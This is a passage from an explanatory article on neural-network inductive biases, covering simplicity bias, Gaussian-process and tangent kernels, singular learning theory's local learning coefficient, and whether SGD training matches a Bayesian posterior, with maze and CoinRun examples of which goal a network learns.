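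They trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set perfectly, and a learner that picked one uniformly at random did no better than chance on the test. The σ_w = 1 network made few errors when the target was simple, and the function it found most often was typically simpler than the target. The σ_w = 8 network did significantly worse on simple targets and tended to find functions more complex than the target. Both did badly when the target was very complex.

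Even the weaker bias was large in absolute terms. At σ_w = 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. This was not enough, because the number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), their combined probability is proportional to

2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K)

With α = 1 the two effects cancel, so every level of complexity receives the same total. With α = 0.9 the total doubles every ten bits, so a level 100 bits higher receives about 1,000 times as much. Mingard and colleagues found that the totals were nearly equal at σ_w = 1 and rose steeply with complexity at σ_w = 8.

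Giving each complexity level the same total prior probability is enough to favour simple solutions after training. A typical complex function has one chance in 2⁶⁴ of matching 64 given labels, so conditioning on the data removes almost all the probability at the complex levels. The simple levels contain few functions, and if the target is one of them, it keeps all its prior probability.

Mingard and colleagues then tested whether Bayes' rule predicts the result of training. A function either fits the training set or it does not, so its likelihood is 1 or 0. Averaged over random training sets of m examples, a function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits with probability (1 − ε)^m. This gives

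average P(f | S) ∝ P(f) · (1 − ε)^m

A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs would fit 64 random examples about once in 850 attempts. Most individual functions are too improbable to measure, so Mingard and colleagues grouped them by complexity. For each level of complexity, they multiplied the total prior probability by the average likelihood of the five most accurate functions. They compared the result with the functions that networks reached in 1,000 training runs, each with different starting weights and training examples. The prediction captured the main trends for both values of σ_w, across several targets and sizes of training set.

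This success matters because σ_w affects training as well as the prior. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) varied the scale of the starting weights in image classifiers. With SGD and a low learning rate, test accuracy ranged from 85.0% to 58.6%, though every network fitted at least 99.5% of its training data. The range shrank to about 4 percentage points with Adam, a method that adapts the step size for each weight, and to zero with a well-tuned version of SGD. The classifiers rescaled the signals inside each layer, which largely cancels the effect of weight scale on the function a random network computes, so the differences in accuracy probably came from training. In the seven-input experiment, by contrast, a calculation that ignored training predicted the difference between the two networks.

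Mingard and colleagues saw similar patterns in image classifiers trained on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 photographs. Error rose with σ_w and rose further in deeper networks. The researchers could not calculate the likelihoods for networks of this size, so the full Bayesian prediction has been confirmed only for the small system. Whether gradient training samples from the posterior more generally is a separate question.

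### What counts as simple depends on the architecture

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) argue that each neural network architecture favours a particular level of complexity. This level is low for the most popular designs, but neural networks have no inherent bias towards simplicity. They assigned random weights to many kinds of network and evaluated each on a grid of inputs. They measured how rapidly the output varied, by breaking it down into waves and into polynomials, and how well it compressed.

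Almost every ReLU network with random weights computed a simple function, whatever its depth or the size of its weights. With tanh or sine units, the functions became much more complex as depth and weight size increased. Adding more units per layer made no difference to complexity. Residual connections, which let a signal bypass a layer, lowered complexity, while multiplying internal signals together, as the attention layers of language models do, raised it. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no bias towards low or high frequencies. With random weights, it computed functions that looked like white noise, and it was practically useless for learning.

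Trained networks still favoured the level of complexity they had favoured before training. In one task, the label depended on the remainder when the sum of the inputs was divided by 10, 7 or 4, and it alternated faster with smaller divisors. A ReLU network could fit the training data in all three versions but generalised only when the divisor was 10. Some networks with other activation functions generalised in all three, once the experimenters had tuned a multiplier that raised the preferred complexity.

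The same multiplier changed which of two cues a network used. Each image showed a handwritten digit beside a band of colour, and both matched the label during training. Networks with a low preferred complexity relied on the colour. Networks with an intermediate preferred complexity learned the digit best, and accuracy on the digit fell at higher levels. If the digit were the intended cue, the network most biased towards simplicity would have been a poor choice.

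These effects appear in language models too, at least before training. Teney and colleagues used GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to generate 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens, with new random weights for each sequence. The sequences were fairly repetitive. Replacing the model's usual activation function with ReLU made them simpler, and replacing it with tanh or sine made them more complex.

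In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) later searched for the activation function that best suited each task. They built it from straight segments, which they adjusted to improve accuracy on held-out data, retraining the network from new random weights each time. For image classification, the search gave almost no improvement over ReLU. When they trained networks to predict the class of the same images as a number, irregular activation functions did clearly better and produced more complex functions. On 22 tasks of exact calculation, a single activation function learned for all of them averaged 61.5% accuracy, against 19.9% for ReLU.

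The search could also change which cue a network relied on. On images that paired a handwritten digit with a photograph, a ReLU network relied entirely on the digit and did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. A different activation function made the network rely more on the photograph, but with enough further training it again relied mainly on the digit, so the change had weakened the preference without removing it.

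All this makes simplicity hard to measure with a single number. On one set of images, Teney and colleagues found networks of equal measured complexity but different accuracy, so the activation functions must have differed in some other way. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, found another problem in CLIP, a family of models that match images to text. Smoother activation functions made one of these models more sensitive to broad patterns relative to fine detail, raising the ratio from 1.59 to 2.42, but the complexity measure that Teney and colleagues had used in 2025 barely changed.

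A rule that is short to state can also be complex for a network. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained networks on parity rules, where the label depends on whether an odd number of certain input bits are 1. The network has to learn which bits matter, and this gets harder as the input grows. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, handled noisy labels better than plain fully connected networks but did worse on long parity rules. Paren attributes this to transformers having a stronger simplicity bias, though the two kinds of network also differed in size and training settings.

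Paren lists several rival definitions of a simple feature, such as low frequency or ease of extraction from an untrained network, and expects them to agree in most practical cases. Another approach ranks features by how easily a network learns them. That ranking cannot predict which goal a network will adopt if the only evidence for it is what the network learned.

### Why very wide networks are Gaussian processes

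For very wide networks, mathematics can replace sampling. Consider a network with one hidden layer of n units:

f(x) = (1/√n) · Σⱼ vⱼ · φ(wⱼ · x)

Here φ is the activation function, wⱼ holds the weights coming into unit j, and vⱼ is the weight going out. Suppose all the weights are independent random numbers with mean zero. For a fixed input x, the output is then a sum of n independent terms with the same distribution. By the central limit theorem, the sum's distribution approaches a bell curve as n grows.

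The same argument applies to several inputs at once, so their outputs jointly follow a multivariate bell curve. A random function with this property for every finite set of inputs is a Gaussian process. Since the mean is zero, the covariance between outputs determines the whole prior:

k(x, x′) = E[f(x) · f(x′)] = σ_v² · E[φ(w · x) · φ(w · x′)]

where σ_v² is the variance of the outgoing weights. The function k is the kernel. It measures how similar the model takes two inputs to be, and so how far a lesson from one carries over to the other. For ReLU units and inputs of equal length, the correlation between outputs is 1 if the inputs point in the same direction, about 0.32 if they are at right angles and 0 if they are opposite. After learning that the output at one input is 1, the model therefore predicts 0.32 for an input at right angles to it.

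In deeper networks, each layer's kernel can be computed from that of the layer below. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017) proves that infinitely wide deep networks are equivalent to Gaussian processes, so exact Bayesian inference can be used to predict numerical outputs. As trained networks became wider, their accuracy on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 approached that of the Gaussian process.

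The approximation can be good at ordinary widths. Valle Pérez and colleagues used ten images of digits and a network with two hidden layers of 784 units each. Across ten million random draws, the network produced each labelling about as often as the Gaussian process did. Ten images are few, however, and the test did not examine what happens during training.

### The complexity penalty in the log-determinant

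For a Gaussian process, the evidence has an exact formula. With m training examples, targets y and noise of variance σ²,

log P(y | X) = −½ · yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y − ½ · log |K + σ²I| − (m/2) · log 2π

where X stands for the training inputs, K is the table of kernel values for every pair of them, and I is the identity matrix. Rasmussen (2022), in *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters*, describes the formula as a data-fit term combined with a complexity penalty and adds that "Occam's Razor is automatic".

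The first term measures how well the targets match the pattern of similarities in the kernel. The second, the log-determinant, penalises complexity. The determinant grows with the volume of the region over which the prior spreads its predictions for the training inputs, so a more flexible prior has a larger determinant.

A case with two training inputs and no noise shows how the terms trade off. Suppose each output has a prior variance of 1. One kernel gives the two outputs no correlation, so its determinant is 1. The other gives them a correlation of 0.9, so its determinant is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, which adds about 0.83 to the log evidence. If both targets are 1, the evidence for the second kernel is 3.7 times as high. If the targets are 1 and −1, the second kernel still gains 0.83 from its determinant, but it fits the targets so badly that the evidence for the first is about 3,500 times as high.

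### Learning with a fixed kernel

The Gaussian process describes networks with random weights and their Bayesian posterior. A second kernel describes training by gradient descent. Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced it in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). When a gradient step corrects the output at x′, it moves each parameter in proportion to that parameter's influence on f(x′). These movements also change the output at any other input x, by an amount proportional to

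Θ(x, x′) = Σᵢ (∂f(x)/∂θᵢ) · (∂f(x′)/∂θᵢ)

In most networks, Θ changes as the parameters move. But in the limit of infinite width, under the standard scaling of the weights, each parameter barely moves and Θ stays at its starting value. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) explains that training is then equivalent to regression with a fixed kernel. Researchers call this regime lazy learning.

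A fixed kernel favours some patterns over others. Mathematically, one can split any function into components called eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue λ. For a Gaussian process, λ is the prior variance of the amount of that component in a random function. Suppose that m noisy examples cover the inputs evenly enough for the components not to interfere. The posterior mean then recovers a fraction

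mλ / (mλ + σ²)

of each component. With σ² = 1, a component with λ = 1 is 91% recovered after 10 examples. A component with λ = 0.01 is only 9% recovered at that point and needs 1,000 examples to reach 91%.

Components with large eigenvalues need fewer examples to learn, which is known as spectral bias. In ReLU networks these components are typically smooth, slowly varying patterns. *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics* (2026) notes that a similar ordering appears over the course of lazy training, because the eigenvalues of the tangent kernel determine how fast the network learns each component. In this setting, a function is simple if it consists mostly of components with large eigenvalues. Mingard and colleagues point out that kernel theory can be used to calculate how well a kernel must match the data for good generalisation, but does not so easily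 explain why real networks match real data.

### Two cues that always agree

Spectral bias determines the order in which a network learns the components of a function that training examples can identify. But when two cues agree in every training example, no number of examples can identify how much each cue matters. A small linear model illustrates how a kernel handles this case.

Let A and B each be 1 or −1. In the maze, A might be the side on which the corner lies and B the side on which the cheese lies. The model computes

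f = w_A · A + w_B · B

and its sign determines which way the mouse goes. Before training, the weights are independent with mean zero, and their prior variances are 4 for w_A and 1 for w_B. The cues always agree in training, and the target equals their shared value. The data therefore require only that w_A + w_B = 1.

The posterior means split this total in proportion to the weights' prior variances, giving 4/5 = 0.8 for w_A and 1/5 = 0.2 for w_B. Each weight has a posterior variance of 4 × 1/(4 + 1) = 0.8, but the two always sum to 1. When the cues conflict, with A = 1 and B = −1, the output is therefore w_A − w_B = 2w_A − 1, which has a mean of 0.6, a variance of 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 and a standard deviation of about 1.8. A network sampled from the posterior gives a positive output, and so follows A, only about 63% of the time.

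The kernel k(x, x′) = 4AA′ + BB′ gives the same mean directly. It equals 5 between a training input and itself, and 4 − 1 = 3 between the training input A = B = 1 and the conflict. The prediction is therefore 3/5 of the training target.

A learner that had to choose between the rules "follow A" and "follow B", with prior odds of 4 to 1 in favour of A, would also have a mean prediction of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Each sampled system would follow a single rule, and 80% would follow A. With the kernel, however, nearly every sampled network gives some weight to both cues, and in some networks the weight on one cue is negative.

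| Prior | Mean prediction in the conflict | Share of samples that follow A |
|---|---|---|
| Two pure rules, odds 4 to 1 | 0.6 | 80% |
| Blended weights, variances 4 and 1 | 0.6 | 63% |
| Blended weights, variances 0.04 and 0.01 | 0.6 | over 99.9% |

The last row shows that the ratio of the variances determines the mean, while their overall size determines how much individual networks differ. Smaller variances produce more consistent behaviour but make the training data less probable. The evidence for the prior in the last row is about 2,000 times lower than for the prior above it, because weights that small rarely sum to 1.

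Samples still disagree when A is made much stronger. If the variance of w_B stays at 1 and the variance of w_A grows without limit, the mean prediction rises to 1, but only 69% of samples follow A. In the others, the sampled value of w_B reverses the output. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents behaved more uniformly across training runs than these samples do.

### Where the kernel picture stops

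A kernel method is a linear model on a fixed, possibly very large, set of features. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) contrasts kernel methods with ordinary networks, which learn features during training. It reports a common belief that feature learning is why these networks outperform kernels on some tasks. Even infinitely wide networks can learn features. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes the mean-field regime, an infinite-width limit in which, unlike in the kernel limit, the learned representations change.

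Feature learning can turn a blend into something close to a choice. Suppose the model from the last example computes

f = 2u² · A + v² · B

with both u and v starting at 0.01. At the start, the tangent kernel is proportional to 4AA′ + BB′, the same kernel as before. If it stayed fixed, training would again produce weights of about 0.8 and 0.2. In fact each cue's weight grows in proportion to its current size, and the weight on A grows at twice the relative rate of the weight on B. By the time the model fits the training data, the weights are about 0.993 and 0.007. In the conflict it predicts 0.99 instead of 0.6. The ratio of A to B in the tangent kernel has meanwhile risen from 4 to about 280.

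The size of this effect depends on the starting values of u and v. If both start at 0.1, the weights end at about 0.93 and 0.07, and the prediction in the conflict is 0.86. Large networks are far more complicated than this two-parameter model, but the example shows that a small initial advantage can grow during training in a way that a fixed kernel does not capture.

Theory for this regime is less developed. According to *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* (2026), kernels support a complete account of training, generalisation and Bayesian inference, while feature learning has no comparable tools. Partial results exist for simpler systems such as deep linear networks, which have no activation function. *Lecture notes* (2026) describes these networks in the limit where width and the amount of data grow together, and the kernel then behaves as if only its overall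 scale had changed. For the two cues, such a change would leave the mean prediction at 0.6 and affect only how often individual networks follow A.

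## How is complexity measured when many parameter settings are equivalent?

Kernel theory covers networks whose features stay fixed. When a network learns its features, the evidence is still an average over weight settings, but the Laplace approximation can no longer estimate it, because it requires a peak that falls away in every direction. Neural networks have flat directions, along which changing the weights leaves the function the same. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for such models. It replaces the number of parameters with a measure of how plentiful the nearly equivalent settings are, and this changes which solutions count as simple.

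### Where the bell curve fails

For example, a network with one input x and two weights a and b in series computes f(x) = a·b·x. If the correct output is always zero, apart from some noise, then every setting with a = 0 or b = 0 is exactly right, so the best settings form two lines that cross at the origin. The loss, which is the average negative log-likelihood per example, exceeds its minimum by a²b² in convenient units.

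At the point a = 1, b = 0, the loss curves upwards in the b direction but stays flat in the a direction, so the matrix of second derivatives has a determinant of zero. The Occam factor divides by the square root of that determinant, so Laplace's method gives an infinite answer.

The same thing happens in practical networks. In a ReLU network, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it doesn't change the network's output. If a unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) reports that for feedforward ReLU networks the matrix is degenerate at every optimal setting. The usual derivation of the BIC therefore contains "a serious mathematical error" when applied to deep networks.

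Statisticians call a model regular if different parameter settings always give different predictions and every small change in the parameters alters those predictions to first order. A model that fails either condition is singular.

### Counting the settings that nearly fit

A singular model has no well-defined peak width, but one can still ask how much of the parameter space fits almost perfectly. Let v(ε) be the prior volume of the settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. Watanabe showed that as ε shrinks, under fairly mild conditions,

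v(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. The multiplicity m is a whole number that adds a slowly varying correction, and c is a constant. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) applies the definition to the neighbourhood of a single solution. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how fast the volume of nearly equally good settings around that solution shrinks. A low LLC means the volume shrinks slowly, so many nearby settings work almost as well.

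Models with two parameters show how the exponent varies:

| Excess loss near the solution | λ | Volume left when ε falls 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | 1 | 1/10,000 |
| a² (b has no effect) | 1/2 | 1/100 |
| a²b² | 1/2 | 1/100, times a slowly growing factor |
| a²b⁴ | 1/4 | 1/10 |

The differences are large even at moderate tolerances. If both parameters range from −1 to 1 and ε is 0.0001, the settings that fit the ordinary bowl a² + b² occupy a small disc covering about 0.008% of the square. The settings that fit a²b² occupy a band around the lines a = 0 and b = 0, covering about 5.6%.

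In a regular model with d parameters, λ is d/2, but in a singular model it can be much lower. Lau and colleagues also interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify a setting with half the error, once the error is already small. Because the loss depends on the data, changing the training data can change a solution's LLC even if its weights stay the same.

### The free energy formula

These volumes give an estimate of the evidence. With n examples, a setting whose average loss is 1/n above the minimum has a total log-likelihood only 1 lower than the best, so it fits the data almost as well. Settings with much higher loss contribute little to the evidence. The evidence is therefore roughly the best likelihood times the volume v(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ) when m = 1.

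The free energy F is the negative logarithm of the evidence. Watanabe's theorem, as Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, states it, makes the argument exact:

F = n · L + λ · log n − (m − 1) · log log n + a remainder that stays bounded

where L is the loss of the best setting on the training data. The first term measures fit and the second penalises complexity. In the regular case λ is d/2, which gives back the BIC. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) accordingly describes the formula as a far-reaching generalisation of the Laplace approximation.

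A network with a million parameters and an LLC of 500 would have a penalty of 500 · log n, compared with 500,000 · log n under the BIC. This helps explain how a Bayesian learner can use a very large network without overfitting. In Levine's account, if the model can represent the truth exactly, its expected error on new data from the same source is about λ/n, so it depends on λ rather than the number of weights.

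### Estimating the LLC

Mathematicians can calculate λ exactly for small models using tools from algebraic geometry, but exact results for larger models are rare. According to *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026), researchers have found λ for deep linear networks but have only upper bounds on it for several kinds of three-layer network.

The practical alternative is to disturb a trained network and measure how much worse it gets. Lau and colleagues start from a solution w* and draw settings w near it from a softened posterior, in which the data count for less by a factor β = 1/log n. A penalty on distance keeps the samples close to w*. The estimate is

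λ̂ = n · β · [average loss of the samples − loss at w*]

An example with one parameter shows why this works. If the excess loss is w², n · β times the samples' average excess loss is 1/2, which is the correct λ. If the excess loss is w⁴, the samples spread more widely, but n · β times their average excess loss is only 1/4, which is also correct. Lau and colleagues draw the samples using SGD with random noise added at each step.

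The method runs on large networks, but its accuracy there is uncertain. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that theory does not guarantee that the sampler converges, and that tuning it without known values to check against can take a lot of computation. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect support for the method in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. They compressed Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, for example by storing the weights less precisely. Models with higher estimated LLCs tolerated less compression, and the relationship was nearly linear over much of training.

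### A simple solution against a more accurate one

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the free energy formula to compare two solutions in the same network. Let u be a simple solution that does not do what the designers intended, and v a complex one that does. The posterior probability of the region around each is proportional to its evidence, so the log-odds between them are the difference of their free energies:

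log [P(u) / P(v)] ≈ n · [L(v) − L(u)] + [λ(v) − λ(u)] · log n

The first term favours the solution with the lower loss, and the second favours the one with the lower LLC. The first term grows in proportion to n, so the solution with the lower loss is eventually preferred, but the second term can outweigh the first until n is large.

Suppose the complex solution has a loss lower by 0.01 per example and a local learning coefficient higher by 100. After n examples, the log-odds for the simple solution are then −0.01n + 100 · log n. The simple solution is favored while n / log n is below 100/0.01 = 10,000, or until about 117,000 examples.

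| Examples | Log-odds for the simple solution |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | +681 |
| 10,000 | +821 |
| 100,000 | +151 |
| 120,000 | −30 |

For the first 10,000 examples, more data strengthens the preference for the simple, less accurate solution. The preference later reverses abruptly, from odds of about 4 million to one for the simple solution at 115,000 examples to about 190,000 to one against it at 118,000.

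A gap of 0.01 could arise if one example in a hundred were disambiguating and the simple solution gave the correct outcome on those examples about 37% as much probability as the complex one did. The learner would then need roughly 1,170 disambiguating examples before it switched to the complex solution, whereas one was enough to reverse odds of 256 to 1 in the maze calculation. A large difference in LLC is therefore one possible reason why agents kept improving as the coin moved in more CoinRun levels, although the theorem concerns independent examples and those agents learned from rewards. Elliott and colleagues have since extended the formula to rewards.

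Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues warn that human values may be complex enough for a simpler solution to win in this way.

### When both goals fit equally well

If the training data leave the goal open, the two losses are equal and the first term disappears. The odds then depend on the LLCs alone:

P(u) / P(v) ≈ C · n^(λ(v) − λ(u))

where C is a constant. With a difference of 2, the power of n is a million at 1,000 examples and a hundred million at 10,000. More data of the same kind therefore make the simpler goal ever more probable.

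In the earlier maze example, the odds stayed at four to one after a million corner mazes because the goals had no adjustable parameters to narrow. The odds also stay fixed under the function prior, where a function either fits the data or doesn't. But a network's weights and the probabilities it assigns to its outputs vary continuously, so each further example requires slightly more precise weights. The volume of adequate settings shrinks faster around the solution with the higher LLC, so the odds keep changing. If a network's outputs were all-or-nothing, and each rule filled a solid block of parameter space, both LLCs would be zero and the odds would stay fixed.

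*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) tested the prediction by deliberately changing the LLCs. Small transformers were trained to judge whether a sequence of brackets was correct. In the training data, every sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets was also properly nested, so a network could learn either to count brackets or to check the nesting. Accuracy on sequences with equal numbers in the wrong order showed which rule a network followed. Most networks learned to count, and average accuracy on these sequences was 0.31.

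They then looked for training examples that would raise one rule's LLC more than the other's. Sequences that were properly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end raised the LLC of networks that checked nesting and barely changed the LLC of networks that counted. After retraining on data enriched with such sequences, all 100 networks counted, with an average accuracy of 0.004. Both rules reject these sequences, so a better fit to the new examples does not explain why the networks counted.

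For the reverse intervention, Wang and Murfet chose sequences with nearly equal numbers of each bracket, expecting them to raise the LLC of counting. Instead, both rules' LLCs fell, with nesting's falling further. This still shifted the comparison towards nesting, and average accuracy rose to 0.50. Together, the two results are good evidence that relative LLCs help predict which rule a network adopts. They don't isolate the cause, because examples that make a rule harder to encode may also make it slower to learn.

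### Simple does not mean short

Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, show that a low LLC need not mean a short program. They study Turing machines, idealised computers that follow a table of rules. A universal Turing machine reads such a table from a tape and carries it out. They let the universal machine misread symbols on the tape, and treat the probabilities of misreading as the parameters. An ordinary program is then the point where all these probabilities are zero.

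Suppose the machine misreads one symbol with a small probability ε each time it reads that symbol. If one misreading is enough to change the answer, the probability of a wrong answer is proportional to ε. The loss grows as the square of that probability, so it is proportional to ε², and the symbol adds 1/2 to the LLC, as an ordinary parameter would. But some programs still give the right answer after any single misreading. A wrong answer then takes two misreadings, so its probability is proportional to ε², the loss is proportional to ε⁴, and the symbol adds only 1/4. In general, if the program can correct any s errors, each symbol adds at most 1/(2(s + 1)).

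When two programs of equal length give identical answers, the more robust one can therefore have a higher posterior probability. Even a longer program can be more probable than a shorter one. With an alphabet of two symbols, a program of ten symbols that each affect the answer independently has a complexity of 5, while a program of sixteen symbols with single-error correction has a complexity of at most 4.

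Murfet and Troiani analyse a small program that accepts any string containing an A. They run it for two steps on six short inputs, with 30 possible kinds of misreading. For 24 of these kinds, a single misreading with no other errors never changes the answer. If only those 24 can happen, the LLC is at most 24/4 = 6, compared with 12 for a regular model with 24 parameters. The example shows that a preference for low LLC can include a preference for robustness. But the result is an upper bound for a restricted model of a Turing machine, and it does not establish that neural networks favour solutions that correct their own errors.

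The LLC is still a description length in one sense. Urdshals and colleagues consider a message that first specifies a setting of the model and then uses it to encode the data. They give shorter codes to predictions that occupy more of the parameter space. The message is then longer than the best possible one by λ · log n to leading order, where λ is the LLC. This length depends on a code built from the network itself.

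### What the exponent leaves out

This dependence on the network is the main complaint in the post *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. The post argues that a learner's inductive bias comes from its prior and its parameter-function map, and that the theory abstracts away both. One can build a learner in which a complicated function has a lower LLC than a simple one, and the theorem will still apply even though the learner generalises badly from few examples. The post's example is a polynomial model with redundant parameters. In a discussion of the post, Daniel Murfet was unsure whether the example's LLCs came out as described, but he agreed that such learners exist and that the theory does not yet explain why neural networks in particular generalise well.

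The objection is sound, and it applies to goals. The log-odds formula predicts which of two goals will dominate given their LLCs, but it gives no reason to expect "go to the corner" to have a lower LLC than "go to the cheese". Establishing that requires measuring the LLCs or analysing the particular architecture. As Levine notes, the theory does not imply that the solution with the smallest λ is the one the designers intended.

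The formula also describes the limit as n grows without bound. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* does not dispute the limit, but says that the errors at finite n may be very large in networks with many parameters, and that the degeneracy has to be exact. Suppose the excess loss is a² + 0.000001b², with both parameters between −1 and 1. The model is regular, so λ is 1. But with 1,000 examples, changing b alters the total log-likelihood by at most 0.001, so the model behaves as if λ were 1/2. The true value of λ begins to matter only after about a million examples.

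The LLC also omits the constant C, which includes the prior, through the density of starting weights near each solution, and the overall size of each region. C matters little when the losses differ. In the case with a loss gap of 0.01, multiplying the odds for the simple solution by e^50 would only move the switch from about 117,000 examples to 122,000. When the losses are equal, C can decide the outcome. If C were e^(−50), an LLC advantage of 2 would need about 72 billion examples to overcome it. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) therefore estimates the volume instead of the exponent, which also allows comparison between distant regions of parameter space.

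All these calculations describe a Bayesian posterior, whereas Wang and Murfet's networks learned by gradient training. The networks still moved in the predicted direction, but Wang and Murfet call the link between gradient training and the Bayesian posterior "a hypothesis rather than a theorem".

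## Does gradient training choose as a Bayesian posterior would?

A Bayesian posterior gives weight to every parameter setting that fits the data. Gradient training starts from one random setting and adjusts it to reduce the loss until it fits the data. A solution's posterior probability therefore depends on how much of parameter space it fills, while its probability under training depends on how many starting points lead to it.

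Suppose a network has a single weight between 0 and 1. Weights from 0.1 to 0.3 send the mouse to the corner, weights from 0.7 to 0.75 send it to the cheese, and no others fit the training mazes. With a uniform prior, the posterior favours the corner four to one, because the corner's range is 0.2 wide and the cheese's is 0.05. But if the loss has a ridge at 0.5 and slopes down from there to each solution, half the starting points lead to each goal, so training produces the two equally often.

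### Two claims about training

The strong claim is that training samples from the posterior. As *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* formulates it, the probability density of ending at the parameters θ is proportional to

ρ(θ) · exp(−L(θ))

where ρ is a prior based on the starting weights and L is the loss, read as a negative log-likelihood. This predicts how often each goal will appear. If two goals fit equally well and the prior favours one by four to one, about 80% of training runs should adopt it.

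The volume hypothesis makes the weaker claim that training finds solutions that generalise well because they fill most of the parameter space that fits the data. If so, a network picked at random from all those that fit should do about as well on test data as a trained one, although the two might compute different functions.

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* points out that "generalising well" depends on the test as well as the training set. A mouse that always goes to the corner does perfectly on a test of new corner mazes. Results on ordinary test sets can therefore support the volume hypothesis without showing which of two goals training will favour.

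### Counting the functions that training finds

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested the strong claim most directly in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. They trained the same network between 10,000 and a million times on a two-class task, with new starting weights each time, and stopped each run once the network classified every training example correctly. They recorded the network's labels on a fixed test set and treated each distinct list of labels as a function. The share of runs that ended in a function f estimates P_SGD(f | S), where S is the training set. They estimated the posterior probability P_B(f | S) using the Gaussian process that describes very wide networks.

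The two probabilities correlated closely for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, on images of digits and clothing, on film reviews and on radar signals. They also did so for Adam and three other variants of SGD. The posterior probabilities of functions that fit the training set varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and training almost always found functions from the tiny group with the highest probabilities. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the posterior determines the result "to first order", with smaller effects from the optimiser, batch size and learning rate.

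This is good evidence that training does not pick arbitrarily among the functions that fit, but it is weaker evidence about the odds between two particular goals. An estimate can be wrong by a factor of ten and still look accurate on a scale of hundreds of orders of magnitude. The comparison also covered only functions that training had found, so it could have missed others with a high posterior probability. The Gaussian process is exact only for infinitely wide networks, which is why Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, doubt that the result applies to practical ones.

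### Guessing the weights

Another test uses no gradients. The main method in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) was "guess and check", which draws every weight at random and keeps the network only if it classifies all the training examples correctly. The networks had more than 10,000 parameters and learned to separate two classes of image using 2 to 32 training examples. Such a network can fit the training set and still misclassify all 10,000 test images, so the procedure doesn't guarantee good generalisation. Yet the guessed networks reached test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained with SGD.

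The study compared networks with similar training loss, after rescaling their weights. In the slides for a talk on the work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, Chiang acknowledged that SGD would do "much much better" without grouping by loss, because most guessed networks had higher losses.

Peleg and Hein traced much of the apparent agreement to the starting weights. Chiang's team had drawn them uniformly from −1 to 1, which is large for such a network. Large weights produce large outputs, so the loss is almost zero as soon as the network classifies the training images correctly. The tiny gradients then effectively stop SGD, leaving the boundary between the classes close to some of the images. The scale of the weights doesn't affect guess and check in this way, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network doesn't change its classifications.

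With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, guessed networks averaged 82.8% test accuracy. SGD averaged 83.6% from the large starting weights and 96.3% from starting weights on the standard scale. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from guessed networks that already fitted the training images, and further training improved almost all of them. If SGD sampled from the same distribution as guess and check, this further training would have left the overall spread of accuracies unchanged.

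This rules out one version of the strong claim, in which the prior alone determines the weight of every network that fits the training data. A posterior based on the training loss might do better, because that loss keeps falling as a correct classifier becomes more confident.

Widening the network improved SGD but barely affected guess and check, so Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Adding layers made networks found by guess and check worse and never helped SGD, which suggests a bias in the architecture. But these effects depend on the setting. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies models that learn a matrix as a product of other matrices. It proves that in these models, guess and check gets worse with width, eventually becoming inferior to gradient descent, but improves with depth.

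### Measuring the density of solutions

Guess and check becomes impractical beyond a few dozen examples, because almost no random network fits them all. In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a method from physics to estimate how much of parameter space has a given training loss and test performance. They call the logarithm of this volume the entropy. On four tasks, the highest-entropy networks with low training loss did at least as well as networks trained with SGD, as the volume hypothesis predicts.

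The training sets were larger than those for guess and check but still small, with 250 handwritten digits in one task and 2,500 photographs in another. The digit network had only 362 parameters, and the advantage of high-entropy networks shrank as networks became wider. That makes it harder to extend the result to networks with far more parameters than examples.

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko) investigates why these experiments disagree. It uses binary networks, in which every weight is −1 or 1, so the possible networks can in principle be counted. The smallest network has 75,958 weights and therefore 2^75,958 possible settings. The quantity of interest is g(A, Q), the number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q.

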